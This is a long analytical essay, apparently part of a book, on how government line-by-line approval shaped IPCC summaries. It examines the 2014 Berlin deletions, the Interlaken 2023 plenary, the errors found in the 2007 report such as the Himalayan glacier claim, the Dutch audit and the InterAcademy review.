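The worst session of that cycle took place in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014, when Working Group III brought its summary on cutting emissions to 107 governments. Negotiators were then preparing the agreement concluded in Paris at the end of 2015. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, required only developed countries to limit their emissions, and the largest question for Paris was whether the new agreement would keep that division.

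The authors' draft included figures sorting countries' greenhouse gas emissions by region and by income group. Income groups separate middle-income economies with fast-growing emissions from the poorest countries, whereas the Kyoto division puts them together. Many developed countries wanted to reconsider the categories, while several developing countries with growing emissions wanted to keep the old ones.

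Governments had been arguing about the categories for years. According to Hughes, the larger emitters resisted any assessment of them when the Panel agreed the report's outline. The dispute continued in the written comments on the final draft. One reviewer called the statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change "biased and factually incorrect", because developing countries had produced 48 per cent of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010. Comments from the other side included a request to delete the statement that emissions in countries without Kyoto obligations had "grown rapidly", and a demand that a paragraph include the historical responsibility of developed countries.

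In Berlin, a contact group met over three days without agreeing. The governments then removed the figures, the accompanying paragraphs, and the references to the parts of the chapters that contained the material. Mach and colleagues count three deleted figures with ten panels in total, while Hughes counts four figures.

Opponents of the income groups openly worried that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations. According to press reports quoted in Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, developing countries feared that the graphs would let industrialised countries "reframe the discussion on how to share the burden of climate action". When the full Panel accepted the report, Saudi Arabia formally recorded reservations about the groupings and twelve other governments joined it, according to the official record, IPCC (2014). The twelve included Iraq,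 Qatar and Venezuela, but also India, Bolivia, the Bahamas and the Maldives. The last two are low-lying island states with strong reason to want emissions to fall, so a wish to delay climate policy cannot explain all the reservations.

Nobody had shown that the figures were wrong. But the authors could also have accurately presented the same emissions by treaty category, per person or as totals since 1850, and each choice would have helped someone's case in the negotiations, so the dispute was partly about selection. The meeting deleted the income groups without substituting another grouping or showing several side by side, and the summary no longer showed which groups of countries were emitting what.

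### The argument in *Science*

Scientists who wrote the report took the dispute to the journal *Science*, which in July 2014 published the deleted figures along with commentaries that disagreed about what had gone wrong. In one, written with Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, the political scientist David Victor said that "a small number of countries can block findings" that many scientists have agreed are robust (quoted in Carbon Brief).

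Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the Working Group III report, drew a different lesson in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation* (2014). National Geographic (2014) quotes them as saying that the complaint of government overreach rests on a "misleadingly simple interpretation", and that shielding the text from governments would make IPCC reports less effective. In their view, approval gives the summary more weight than other technical reports and is "a process worth preserving". They wanted scientists and policymakers to work together more closely while a report was still being developed.

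Victor found this "overly optimistic". He doubted that earlier conversations would have helped, because the 38,000 comments on the drafts contained almost no hint of the fight over country data that broke out in Berlin. That is hard to reconcile with the comments Hughes reprints, in which governments argue at length about how to classify countries and who is responsible for past emissions, though Victor may have meant the figures specifically. In any case, the authors had some notice of the dispute over categories and still did not find a presentation that both camps would accept. That counts against the remedy Dubash and colleagues proposed, though they had in mind joint work, which goes well beyond a few written comments.

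Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the Working Group's three co-chairs, thought better procedures would not solve the problem. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he attributed it to "the entanglements of facts and values". His group had tried to state its assumptions openly and debate them rationally, and "this enlightened approach came under attack in Berlin". He thought the IPCC risked becoming less relevant to policy unless it found a way to include assessments of climate policy in the summaries that governments approve.

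### Robert Stavins and the section on cooperation

Another part of the same summary is the clearest test of the authors' right of refusal. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, led the chapter on international cooperation with Zou Ji. He wrote to the co-chairs a few days after the Berlin meeting and published the letter on 25 April. Stavins (2014), *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken*, gives a nearly hour-by-hour account.

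The authors finished their draft of the section early on Monday, 7 April, after months of revising it in response to governments' comments. The plenary reached it at about ten o'clock on Friday night. Delegates would not discuss it in the full session, so the co-chairs set up a contact group and gave it two hours. The group met from eleven until after one in the morning, and the plenary approved the result at about three. The approved version left out almost 75 per cent of the draft, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the bold headings. Mach and colleagues put the loss at two thirds, from 677 words to 233, but they measured from the earlier draft that governments had reviewed.

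Stavins wrote that nearly all the delegates in the group, who came from rich and poor countries, large and small, treated any text inconsistent with their negotiating position as unacceptable. Several introduced themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks, and the section assessed research on how well agreements like theirs had worked. Asking them to approve it, he wrote, "created an irreconcilable conflict of interest". Some of his fellow authors joked that the document should be called the Summary by Policymakers. Stavins did not accuse the delegates of bad faith or blame any one country or bloc.

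More than once, a sentence or an example was deleted because one or two countries objected to it. Stavins attributed this to IPCC rules, under which, he said, a single country's dissent can halt approval until someone appeases it. Principle 10 would have let the meeting record the differing views instead, but his letter mentions no attempt to do so. The group had two hours, and multiple governments were unhappy with multiple sentences, so it deleted whatever any government found uncomfortable.

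The co-chairs replied on 28 April in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They acknowledged that parts of the text had been removed because "governments were unlikely to approve all of the findings presented". They argued that the summary was scientifically credible because the authors had also agreed to the approved text.

Stavins had agreed, but he later said he had done so reluctantly. "If I had not agreed, it would have brought down the house of cards," he says in the article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. "They wouldn't have approved. I eventually gave in." He had to choose between a summary without most of his findings and possibly no summary at all, while hundreds of colleagues waited for the result of five years' work. An author in that position can hardly insist on keeping a paragraph, though he can still refuse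 to sign a false statement.

The right of refusal did work against falsehoods. In a second post, *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins (2014) notes that governments only deleted text from his section and never added any. He wrote the post partly because some commentators had used his letter to portray him as an opponent of the IPCC or a climate science sceptic. He was neither, and he continued as an author of the Synthesis Report.

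The section on ethics in the same summary fared better. Although ethics was a touchy subject, the part of the summary on approaches to the problem, including ethics, ended up 13 per cent longer than its draft. John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford and one of the report's authors, was partly responsible for the ethics section. Hughes draws on Broome's published accounts of Berlin to describe the authors' attachment to favourite sentences and the threats that both authors and delegates made as the pressure grew.

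However, the scientists had already removed some politically awkward material themselves before the plenary began. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records a lead author telling the plenary that the team had restructured that part of the summary after governments commented on the draft. The team had played down certain issues, dropped an explicit reference to Article 2, and deleted a paragraph on international cooperation that touched on how to share the effort fairly. Venezuela asked for the reference to Article 2 to be restored, and China, Bolivia, Peru and Tanzania supported the request when the subject first came up.

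### "The chapters kept everything"

The findings deleted from the summary in Berlin stayed in the chapters. The standard reply to complaints about the deletions is that governments changed only the summary. Stavins himself said that the Technical Summary and the 15 chapters were "completely untouched" and kept their full scientific integrity, and the co-chairs, Edenhofer and Victor agreed on the substance. However, the authors did change the underlying report to keep it consistent with the summary, as the rules require, and the IPCC record mentions amended definitions in the glossary.

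The summary's main conclusions also survived. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, compared the approved version with a leaked draft and found several deleted or modified paragraphs and figures. The report still said that limiting the danger would require cutting emissions by 40 to 70 per cent from 2010 levels by mid-century. Yacob Mulugetta, who led the energy chapter, thought the final summary "fairly balanced" and "not hugely changed from before", according to Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*. In the same article, Victor called the amount of lost material "strikingly large". The energy findings were well preserved, but the country data that Victor cared about were not.

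The reply is a good answer to the claim that governments falsified the science, but a weaker one to the complaint that they kept part of it from the summary's intended readers. Field told the Berlin meeting that readers had downloaded the summary on impacts more than 150,000 times in its first week. Few ministers are likely to turn to a 2,000-page volume for a subject that the summary does not mention, and the references to the relevant chapter had been removed along with the figures. Stavins proposed that the IPCC direct the public to the Technical Summary and to the short summaries at the head of each chapter, which governments comment on but do not approve.

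### Interlaken, March 2023

All four kinds of change occurred in a single week during the approval of the latest Synthesis Report, and a wider range of governments took part. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) covers the plenary paragraph by paragraph and names the governments that spoke.

On the first day, France proposed adding a figure from the longer report that traced the chain of causes from emissions to warming. Fifteen governments spoke in favour, from Canada and Germany to Togo and Tunisia. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and India suggested a figure on historical and regional emissions as a way forward. A small group failed to agree. On the last day, France complained that the meeting had hardly discussed its proposal, Saudi Arabia objected again, and the summary was published without either figure. Jim Skea, then co-chair of Working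 Group III, said that many authors shared the disappointment.

On the same page, India tried to remove the statement that carbon dioxide concentrations in 2019 were higher than at any time in at least two million years. India thought it gave policymakers nothing to act on. Nineteen governments defended the statement, many because it conveyed how serious the situation was, and the plenary approved it unchanged.

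These two outcomes suggest that text already on the screen has an advantage. Three governments could keep a figure out, but one government could not get a sentence deleted when nineteen wanted to keep it. Stavins's text was also on the screen, but by his account nearly everyone in his contact group wanted something removed, so the advantage evidently depends on someone in the room being willing to defend the passage.

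The draft said that the tenth of households with the highest emissions per person account for 34 to 45 per cent of household emissions worldwide, and the bottom half for 13 to 15 per cent. India asked to add that about two thirds of the top tenth live in developed countries, and to name the regions where most of the bottom half live. The IPCC authors confirmed that a figure in the longer report contained this information. Bose and Bomzan (2023), in *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval*, report that Kenya, Mexico, Brazil and others supported the addition but the United States blocked it. They wrote for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and they accuse the developed countries of double standards for condemning delays and then causing them. The dispute partly reversed the two camps' positions at Berlin nine years earlier, as a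 rich country now opposed saying where the large emitters lived.

Saudi Arabia won a qualification to a headline statement that compared future emissions from fossil fuel infrastructure with the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The Saudi delegation asked for the words "without additional abatement", and the authors accepted them. Germany thought the phrase sounded like a policy prescription. The revised headline also omitted the budget for 2°C, over objections from Luxembourg and China. The authors explained that including the comparison would have required a further statement. It remained in a paragraph lower down, where it was less prominent.

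Three developing countries, India, Saudi Arabia and China, got another qualification moved from a footnote in the draft to the main text, despite resistance from Germany. The qualification was that most of the computer-modelled paths to lower emissions make no explicit assumptions about fairness between countries. Moving it made the summary more informative, because anyone using those models to decide how much each region should cut would want to know this.

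Several changes strengthened the text. Switzerland had "strong" emissions reductions changed to "deep, rapid, and sustained" ones in a headline, although in a later paragraph "deep, rapid, and sustained" was changed to "strong". Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted the text to say that solar and wind electricity was now cheaper than fossil energy in many regions. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this, and the authors offered a sentence saying that keeping high-emission systems may in some places cost more than replacing them. Whether this counts as dilution depends on which version it is compared with, because the sentence is weaker than the Danish proposal but the draft had no such sentence.

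The authors often used their power to refuse changes. They rejected an Iranian request to mention natural causes of warming, saying the contribution of those causes was minimal. They also turned down requests from several delegates to stress how much worse the risks become if temperatures pass 1.5°C and stay above it for long. When Ecuador questioned a statement's "high confidence" rating, Hoesung Lee, then the IPCC's chair, reminded the meeting that the authors were responsible for the ratings.

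The authors conceded more when governments bargained over balance. Germany and Norway wanted the summary to spell out the limits of carbon capture. Saudi Arabia answered that any such passage should include the benefits, and the authors put a whole paragraph from an earlier summary into a footnote. Saudi Arabia also warned that it would want matching language on the obstacles to solar and other renewables if the summary described the obstacles to technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Bargaining like this produces the overloaded paragraphs called Christmas trees, because every added clause has support in the chapters and the authors have no scientific reason to refuse it.

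On the last afternoon, Saudi Arabia asked the meeting to delete from the longer report a sentence that had already been cut from the summary. One of the authors replied that they had cut it from the summary only for brevity. Switzerland added that the summary must be based on the longer report, but the longer report need not follow the summary. The question of which text governs the other had also caused a lot of trouble after the Madrid meeting in 1995.

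### Too cautious or too gloomy?

IPCC summaries have drawn two opposite complaints for years. One is that they are too cautious. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists, and the IPCC's physical-science reports in particular, had underestimated important changes more often than they had overestimated them. They called this habit "erring on the side of least drama". They proposed that it comes from the norms of science, because researchers who value restraint, scepticism and a dispassionate tone ask for more evidence before endorsing an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one.

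Other critics say the summaries dwell too much on harm. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found in 2010 that the summaries of the 2007 report on impacts mostly singled out negative effects. Richard Tol, an economist who led a chapter of the 2014 report on impacts, withdrew from the team drafting its summary because he thought the drafts had become too alarmist.

Both complaints are mainly about work done before government approval. If Brysse and her colleagues are right, the caution is already present in the projections that scientists publish and the chapters assess, which governments do not edit. Tol objected to drafts his fellow authors wrote before any government had voted on a line. Both complaints can be correct, because a panel may choose mostly harmful effects for its summary and still underestimate how large or how fast they will be.

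Governments can also use approval to push the text towards caution or towards more emphasis on harm. In the 1995 and 2007 disputes over certainty they pushed for caution, and where they succeeded they deserve part of the blame. On impacts, vulnerable countries often push for more emphasis on harm because they want the world to recognise what is happening to them. In Interlaken, one draft sentence singled out Africa, the least developed countries and small island states as places where losses would fall disproportionately. Mexico and Chile wanted Latin America added, and India asked why Asia was missing. By Sunday the list also included Central and South America, Asia and the Arctic, with a footnote on which climatic region southern Mexico belongs to. The authors agreed to most of these additions but refused "Latin America", which they said the literature did not support.

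The authors also resisted a more positive picture of farming. France suggested that a figure on the effects of climate change should mark crops as having both good and bad effects, since some regions benefit from a longer growing season. The authors replied that they had assessed crops globally. That may well be the right scientific answer, but critics who find the summaries too gloomy complain about this kind of choice, and in this case a government was on their side.

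Judging from these cases, the level of caution in the physical science comes mostly from the authors and the literature they assess. The emphasis on harm begins with the authors' choice of what to include, and governments sometimes add to it. Governments are largely responsible for the gaps on which countries emit most, who should pay, and whether past agreements worked, because they are parties to those disputes. The evidence for their role in these gaps is strong for 2014, reasonably good for 2023, and thinner for other sessions. The counts by Mach and colleagues do not help with those other sessions, because they do not record whether a change made a summary more or less alarming.

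Approval may also affect what authors put in their drafts, since they know governments will go through them line by line. The Berlin team had dropped its paragraph on sharing the effort before the session opened. Some of what looks like the scientists' own restraint may therefore be a response to approval, and comparing drafts with final texts will not reveal it, because authors may have left the material out of the draft.

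## The errors found in 2009 and 2010

Government scrutiny might make a summary more accurate even where it makes the wording vaguer. Delegates know their own countries, many can consult experts, and few other readers go through a scientific text as slowly. The 2007 assessment (AR4) can be used to test this. In late 2009 and 2010, scientists and journalists searched it for mistakes, and the Dutch government commissioned an audit, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010). For each of the main mistakes, one can establish whether governments had approved a sentence containing it.

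### The Himalayan glaciers

The best-known mistake was in Working Group II's chapter on Asia. According to the chapter, Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others, and the likelihood of them "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by projecting that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Himalayan glaciers actually cover about 33,000 square kilometres. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) calculated in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to *Science*, that the glaciers could vanish by 2035 only if they lost ice 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999.

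The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF. Cogley and colleagues traced the claim back to a 1999 news story in *New Scientist*, and then to an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain, which gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The area figures apparently came from a 1996 paper by another glaciologist, V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350.

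The WWF report may not have been the real source. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, found most of the paragraph, nearly word for word, in an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, which already had 2035 in place of 2350. The chapter's table of retreating glaciers also matched the magazine's, including an arithmetic error. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, but the magazine divided by 21 and got 135 metres a year instead of 23. The WWF report had the correct figure. The WWF citation first appeared in the final draft, after a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference. Banerjee and Collins speculate that one author pasted in the magazine's text and another later looked for something to cite.

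The IPCC's review gave the authors several chances to catch the false claim. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a study of IPCC procedures by a committee that the world's science academies convened, reconstructs the review from IPCC records. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Two of the twelve expert comments on the second draft concerned the claim. David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University, noticed a contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The writing team noted that it had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, and named studies suggesting that they were growing. The team replied that it had been unable to get the references and would consider them for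 the final version, but it did not change the text. The committee blamed both the authors and the review editors, whose job was to make sure that authors dealt with comments.

The Japanese government also questioned the chapter. Banerjee and Collins found two of its comments, missing from the InterAcademy table, that queried the stated probability. The team answered that it had made "appropriate revisions", but it had only added "likely" before "shrink". Japan's comments therefore had about as little effect as the experts' comments.

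Some IPCC contributors knew enough about glaciers to catch the error. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, noted that the physical-science volume contained a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who co-wrote that chapter, says he alerted the IPCC to the faulty paragraph in 2006, before publication. He told MIT Technology Review (*Climate change authority admits mistake*, 2010) that a careful reading of the impacts report by even one of Working Group I's many glaciologists during the normal review would have made the difference.

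### India's objection

The draft summary that governments reviewed in 2006 contained a version of the claim, quoted in The Hindu, that at current warming rates the glaciers could shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the 2030s. India called this "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to supply a reference or delete it. According to the InterAcademy table, the authors replied that they had removed the boxes and cut the text to about eight to ten lines for each sector or region. The approved summary does not contain the sentence.

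This is good evidence for letting governments read drafts, but weaker evidence for line-by-line approval, because India objected in writing and the authors removed the boxes before delegates met to approve the summary. It is also possible that the authors would have removed the glacier sentence without India's comment. The record of government comments (IPCC 2006) shows that they dropped figures and boxes throughout the summary. Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia and others had complained that the figures were confusing, oversimplified or lacking in dates, and the European Union had complained that the boxes left out positive effects.

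Defenders of approval can answer that India read the summary carefully because it would later have to approve it. That is plausible, and it would explain why India asked what the source was, the most basic question, which most reviewers had not asked. But approval may also lead governments to concentrate on the summary and neglect the chapters. Neither the Indian government nor any Indian expert commented on the stronger claim in the chapter, and The Hindu concluded that the country's reviewers had read only the summary.

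Nobody took India's request for a reference back to the chapter either, though it applied equally to the paragraph that the summary's figures came from. Trying to answer it would probably have exposed the whole chain of copying. The claim stayed in the chapter, and the sentence about shrinkage stayed in the Technical Summary, which governments accept without discussing it line by line. The approved summary kept a milder sentence, that melting glaciers in the Himalayas would increase flooding and affect water resources within two to three decades. The Dutch auditors considered this generally correct, although they expected the effect on water supplies in that period to be rather limited.

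Cogley and colleagues also criticised a 2009 discussion paper from India's environment ministry, which suggested that the region's ice may still be adjusting to climatic conditions from up to 15,000 years ago. They called this conjecture "no-less mistaken" than the IPCC's claim, so India's objection does not show that governments are generally good judges of glacier science.

The IPCC's leaders responded on 20 January 2010, the day *Science* published the letter online. In a statement (IPCC, 2010), they acknowledged "poorly substantiated estimates" of the glaciers' retreat and of the date of their disappearance, and regretted the "poor application" of the panel's procedures. They defended the Synthesis Report's broader conclusion that shrinking glaciers and snow cover would reduce water supplies in regions fed by mountain ranges. By then the claim about when the glaciers would disappear had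 been in print for nearly three years, and the IPCC's chairman had recently repeated it in good faith, as Cogley and colleagues noted. In early February readers could still download the section without any warning that part of it was wrong.

### Figures that came from governments

The publicity led a journalist at the Dutch weekly *Vrij Nederland* to check what the report said about the Netherlands. According to the chapter on Europe, 55 per cent of the country lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26 per cent. Another 29 per cent is at risk of flooding from rivers, so 55 per cent is the total share prone to flooding.

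The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, a government body, had supplied the incorrect text in 2005. It later took the blame, saying that the IPCC authors were not at fault for relying on a Dutch agency for information about the Netherlands. The Dutch transport ministry had published a similar figure, about 60 per cent, in 2007. The chapter's reviewers missed the error, and the IPCC issued a correction in April 2010. The figure never appeared in a summary, so governments did not review it line by line. If they had, the Dutch delegation would have been the natural one to check it, and parts of its own government accepted a similar figure.

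The approved summaries of the impacts report and the Synthesis Report did include a claim that yields from rain-fed agriculture in some African countries could fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020. The Dutch agency found that the chapter relied on a 2003 report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which referred to official submissions by Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia under the UN climate convention. Only Morocco's gave a decline for 2020, when cereal yields might fall by 50 per cent in dry years and by 10 per cent in normal years. Morocco's submission cited a 2001 study, but neither the agency nor the IPCC authors could produce a copy.

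The summaries therefore presented a figure for droughts in one country as a possible fall in yields in several countries. The impacts summary introduced it with a sentence about climate variability, which helped readers somewhat. The agency thought the statement could easily mislead people into expecting average yields to halve. The authors defended it by saying that the three countries have similar climates, and that yields there had already dropped by nearly 70 per cent in individual years between 2000 and 2006. That makes the figure more plausible for a bad year, but the chapter did not include this explanation.

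The claim also seems to have entered the chapter after the last round of expert and government review, although the agency found no comment that would have prompted the addition. Governments then approved it twice in 2007, at the sessions for the impacts summary and for the Synthesis Report. These sessions could hardly have caught the error, because delegates and authors check that the summary agrees with the chapters, and here it did. Finding the problem would have required following the reference through two more documents. That is work for reviewers, who have months to do it, but they had apparently not seen the sentence.

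### The Dutch audit

On 28 January 2010 the Dutch parliament passed a resolution stating that the IPCC's reliability ought to be beyond dispute but was now in question, and asking for an investigation. The environment minister gave the task to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. The agency had reasons to be lenient, because its staff had written for the IPCC, it had hosted one of Working Group III's co-chairs during two assessments, and it had caused one of the two errors that prompted the inquiry. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences therefore supervised the work.

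The auditors began with a table in the Synthesis Report's summary that lists 32 expected regional effects of climate change, four for each of eight regions. They traced each statement back through the summary of the impacts report, the Technical Summary and the chapter to the cited literature. They called a fault an "error" only if it required a published correction or a new assessment, and called lesser faults "comments". The comments fell into seven categories, including untraceable references, generalising too far from a local study, and adding material after the last review. The auditors did not redo the science, and they did not systematically check the chapters.

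Of the 32 statements, 24 passed without an error or a comment. Seven drew comments, three of them major. The major comments concerned the claim about African yields, a forecast that less fresh water would be available across most of Asia, and a forecast of declining livestock productivity in Latin America, for which the chapter had evidence only on cattle in Bolivia and Argentina.

The remaining statement contained the only error that the auditors found in an approved summary. It gave 75 to 250 million as the number of Africans who would face greater water stress by 2020 because of climate change. The authors had added up the lowest figures for five parts of the continent to get the bottom of the range and the highest figures to get the top, although those extremes came from different runs of a climate model and could not all occur together. Nigel Arnell, who had written the original study,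 recalculated the range as 90 to 220 million. The auditors considered the difference minor, given how uncertain such projections are.

Across the regional chapters, the audit lists nine inaccurate statements, including the two already known, and four wrong references. The only major new error concerned South African fisheries. The cited study had found that extreme winds and turbulence could become 50 to 60 per cent less frequent, and the chapter misreported this as a 50 to 60 per cent fall in productivity.

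| Statement in the 2007 report | What was wrong | Was it in an approved summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 | No scientific source for the date | No. It was in the chapter, and the Technical Summary had a related claim |
| 55% of the Netherlands is below sea level | The correct figure is 26% | No |
| Fishery productivity off South Africa could fall by 50–60% | The figure referred to the frequency of extreme wind and turbulence | No |
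| 75–250 million Africans will face greater water stress by 2020 | The range should have been 90–220 million | Yes, in two |
| Rain-fed yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020 | A figure for dry years in Morocco, from an untraceable study | Yes, in two |

The agency partly credited government approval for this pattern. Errors in the chapters rarely reach the summary, it wrote, because governments go through that short text line by line and word by word. The three errors it classed as major did stay out of the approved summaries, but the agency did not test its explanation, and there are others. The glacier claim was removed before the session, and there is no sign that anyone proposed the Dutch or the fisheries figure for the summary. Authors also put their most important and best-supported findings in a summary, and more of them read it. A summary checked only by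 scientists might have been just as accurate. Judging the effect of approval would require errors that were in the draft when the session opened and gone when it closed. None of these cases fits that description, and the two faulty African statements passed through approval.

The auditors found no errors that undermined the main conclusions and called the 32 statements well founded overall. They assessed only the regional effects, taking the physical science as their starting point. The IPCC welcomed the report as a confirmation of its key findings. In *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*, Pielke (2010) described the full text as "considerably more hard-hitting than the press release". The press release did not mention that a quarter of the government-approved statements drew either a correction or a comment, although most of these corrections and comments were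 about missing explanations and did not show that a finding was false.

The auditors' most general criticism was that the summary stressed harm. The Australia and New Zealand chapter described six key risks and four key benefits, but the summary table listed several risks and only one benefit, an initial gain for farming in New Zealand. It listed African crops that would probably do worse but none that would do better, and it left out the likely growth in Russian forestry. It also gave how many people climate change would expose to water stress, without mentioning that population growth would expose many more.

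Martin Parry, who had co-chaired Working Group II, told the auditors that the focus on harmful effects was deliberate. The authors had picked the effects that policymakers most needed to deal with. Most effects are harmful because people have adapted their activities to the present climate, and people can often take advantage of the benefits without help from policy. The agency accepted this as a legitimate "risk-oriented" approach but objected that the report did not explain it. Its analysts had at first taken the results for alarmism. It recommended that future summaries give the full range of effects, good and bad, and treat the worst risks in a separate section.

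In written comments in 2006, the European Union pointed out that the draft text on regions and sectors generally left out positive effects, and asked the authors to include them. The authors replied that they had removed the boxes. Governments then approved a summary with much the same emphasis. The auditors held that all of them, including the Dutch, had implicitly endorsed the approach by approving the summary.

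### Leaked emails and the loss of trust

The glacier error became news soon after a separate controversy. In November 2009, weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, whose temperature records IPCC authors use. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data and suppressing dissent. In one email, Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, but that report, published in 2007, cites both.

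In 2010, a House of Commons committee and two panels set up by the university found no evidence that the scientists had falsified their results. The most thorough inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, found nothing that undermined the IPCC's conclusions but criticised the unit for a lack of openness towards people who asked for data. It also found that a graph the unit had prepared for the cover of a 1999 WMO report was misleading. When the Dutch audit appeared in July 2010, the BBC's *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report* described it as the latest in a series of inquiries that had largely backed mainstream climate science.

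The emails raised the question of whether some climate scientists were honest, while the glacier paragraph was careless work by different people in a different field. Timing did a lot to link the two. The editor who introduced Banerjee and Collins's article in February 2010 thought the emails far less serious for the science than the glacier mistake, but expected both, along with the disappointment of Copenhagen, to have a "cumulative impact" on public opinion. The names "glaciergate" and "Climategate" also helped link them. Jeffrey Kargel, who co-wrote the letter to *Science*, complained to colleagues in Kargel (2010), *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*, that he hated both names because such terms implied a conspiracy. He called the glacier paragraph "a paragraph comedy of errors" in an otherwise accurate document.

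The glacier error also seemed to confirm the suspicion, raised by the emails, that climate scientists exaggerated. Critics could now point to a published exaggeration that the IPCC had admitted, in a report it had defended as thoroughly reviewed. The other errors that journalists reported at the time also tended to make climate change look worse, partly because of the emphasis that Parry described.

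Suspicion soon spread to parts of the report unrelated to either affair. The Dutch auditors opened a website for a month and invited experts in the Netherlands to submit possible errors in the regional chapters. They received 40 submissions, most of them about the physical-science volume. The Dutch government and the other IPCC members had accepted all three volumes in 2007, but the Dutch parliament still wanted a check by a national agency.

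## The InterAcademy review and what the IPCC changed

The Dutch audit checked one report's regional findings for the Dutch parliament, but the IPCC's leaders wanted an outside body to examine how the panel produced its reports in general. The chair, co-chairs and senior staff decided early in 2010 to ask for such a review, according to the IPCC's *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the leadership's reply to the finished review. Government delegates welcomed the idea at a UNEP meeting in Bali in February. On 10 March the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, wrote jointly to the InterAcademy Council to request the review.

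The InterAcademy Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They included Mario Molina, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, and the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe. The committee had about four months to complete its review. It heard from IPCC and UN officials and from critics such as the climatologist John Christy, and some members met Ben Santer, Stephen Schneider and Roger Pielke in the United States. More than 400 people contributed, many through a questionnaire that the committee sent to governments, IPCC authors, critics and scientific societies and also opened to anyone online.

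The committee examined the IPCC's procedures and management. It did not assess climate science or judge whether the reports had represented it correctly. The IPCC had helped to commission the review, and its sponsors, UNEP and the WMO, paid for it together with seven member governments. UNEP had signed a $950,000 contract for the work. The committee still proposed a new management structure and a term limit that implied Pachauri had been chair for too long. But member governments, including those seven, would decide what to do with its advice.

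### What the committee said about approval

Line-by-line approval drew more concerns and suggestions from respondents to the review committee's questionnaire than any other part of the process. Most respondents agreed that government buy-in was important, but many feared that governments had political motives for the changes they suggested in the final plenary. The questionnaire was not a representative survey, and the committee reported answers as "most", "many" or "some" without giving numbers.

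The committee offered the reassurance that governments' different political agendas might cancel each other out, and that the co-chairs and lead authors can reject changes that do not fit the chapters. Cancelling out is plausible when governments want to push a sentence in opposite directions. It fails when they share an interest, as they did four years later in Berlin, where delegates from rich and poor countries all cut text about their own treaties. Rejecting changes depends on authors who feel free to object, and the committee noted that an author may be sitting next to their own country's delegation and may even work for that government.

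It also criticised the all-night sessions, which favour people with stamina and countries with large delegations. Hughes's later counts support the point about stamina better than the one about delegation size. Respondents also complained that the summaries lost caveats from the chapters, and the committee thought political considerations might subtly influence the choice of messages. Some respondents blamed the scientists for this, saying the summaries favoured findings that were sensational or popular among the lead authors.

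The committee suggested several possible remedies. The IPCC could require governments to raise every issue before the plenary began and allow no new ones from the floor. Governments could adopt the summary section by section, as they already did with the longer part of the Synthesis Report, and concentrate on key messages. The committee thought this would save time and "lessen the opportunity for political interference".

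The committee formally recommended a much smaller change, that the IPCC revise the process "so that governments provide written comments prior to the Plenary". Governments were already doing this. The committee's diagram of the process shows governments commenting on the final draft of the summary, and its case study of the glacier error reprints India's written comment on an earlier draft. The IPCC's leaders replied that governments already sent such comments, although the rules did not clearly say so. The secretariat made the same point in a separate note, IPCC (2010). The recommendation did not include closing the floor to new issues, which would have been a real change.

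The committee did not explain why it stopped there. One likely reason is that it had little evidence. Its discussion of approval is little more than a page long and gives no example of a sentence that governments had distorted, and the first systematic comparison of drafts with approved texts appeared six years later. The committee also acknowledged that it had not had time to address every issue. Its favourable view of government involvement may also have contributed, since it called the partnership between scientists and governments the IPCC's major strength and treated government buy-in as a mark of success. Governments would have had to agree to any reduction in their control over the text, though nothing in the report shows that this influenced the committee.

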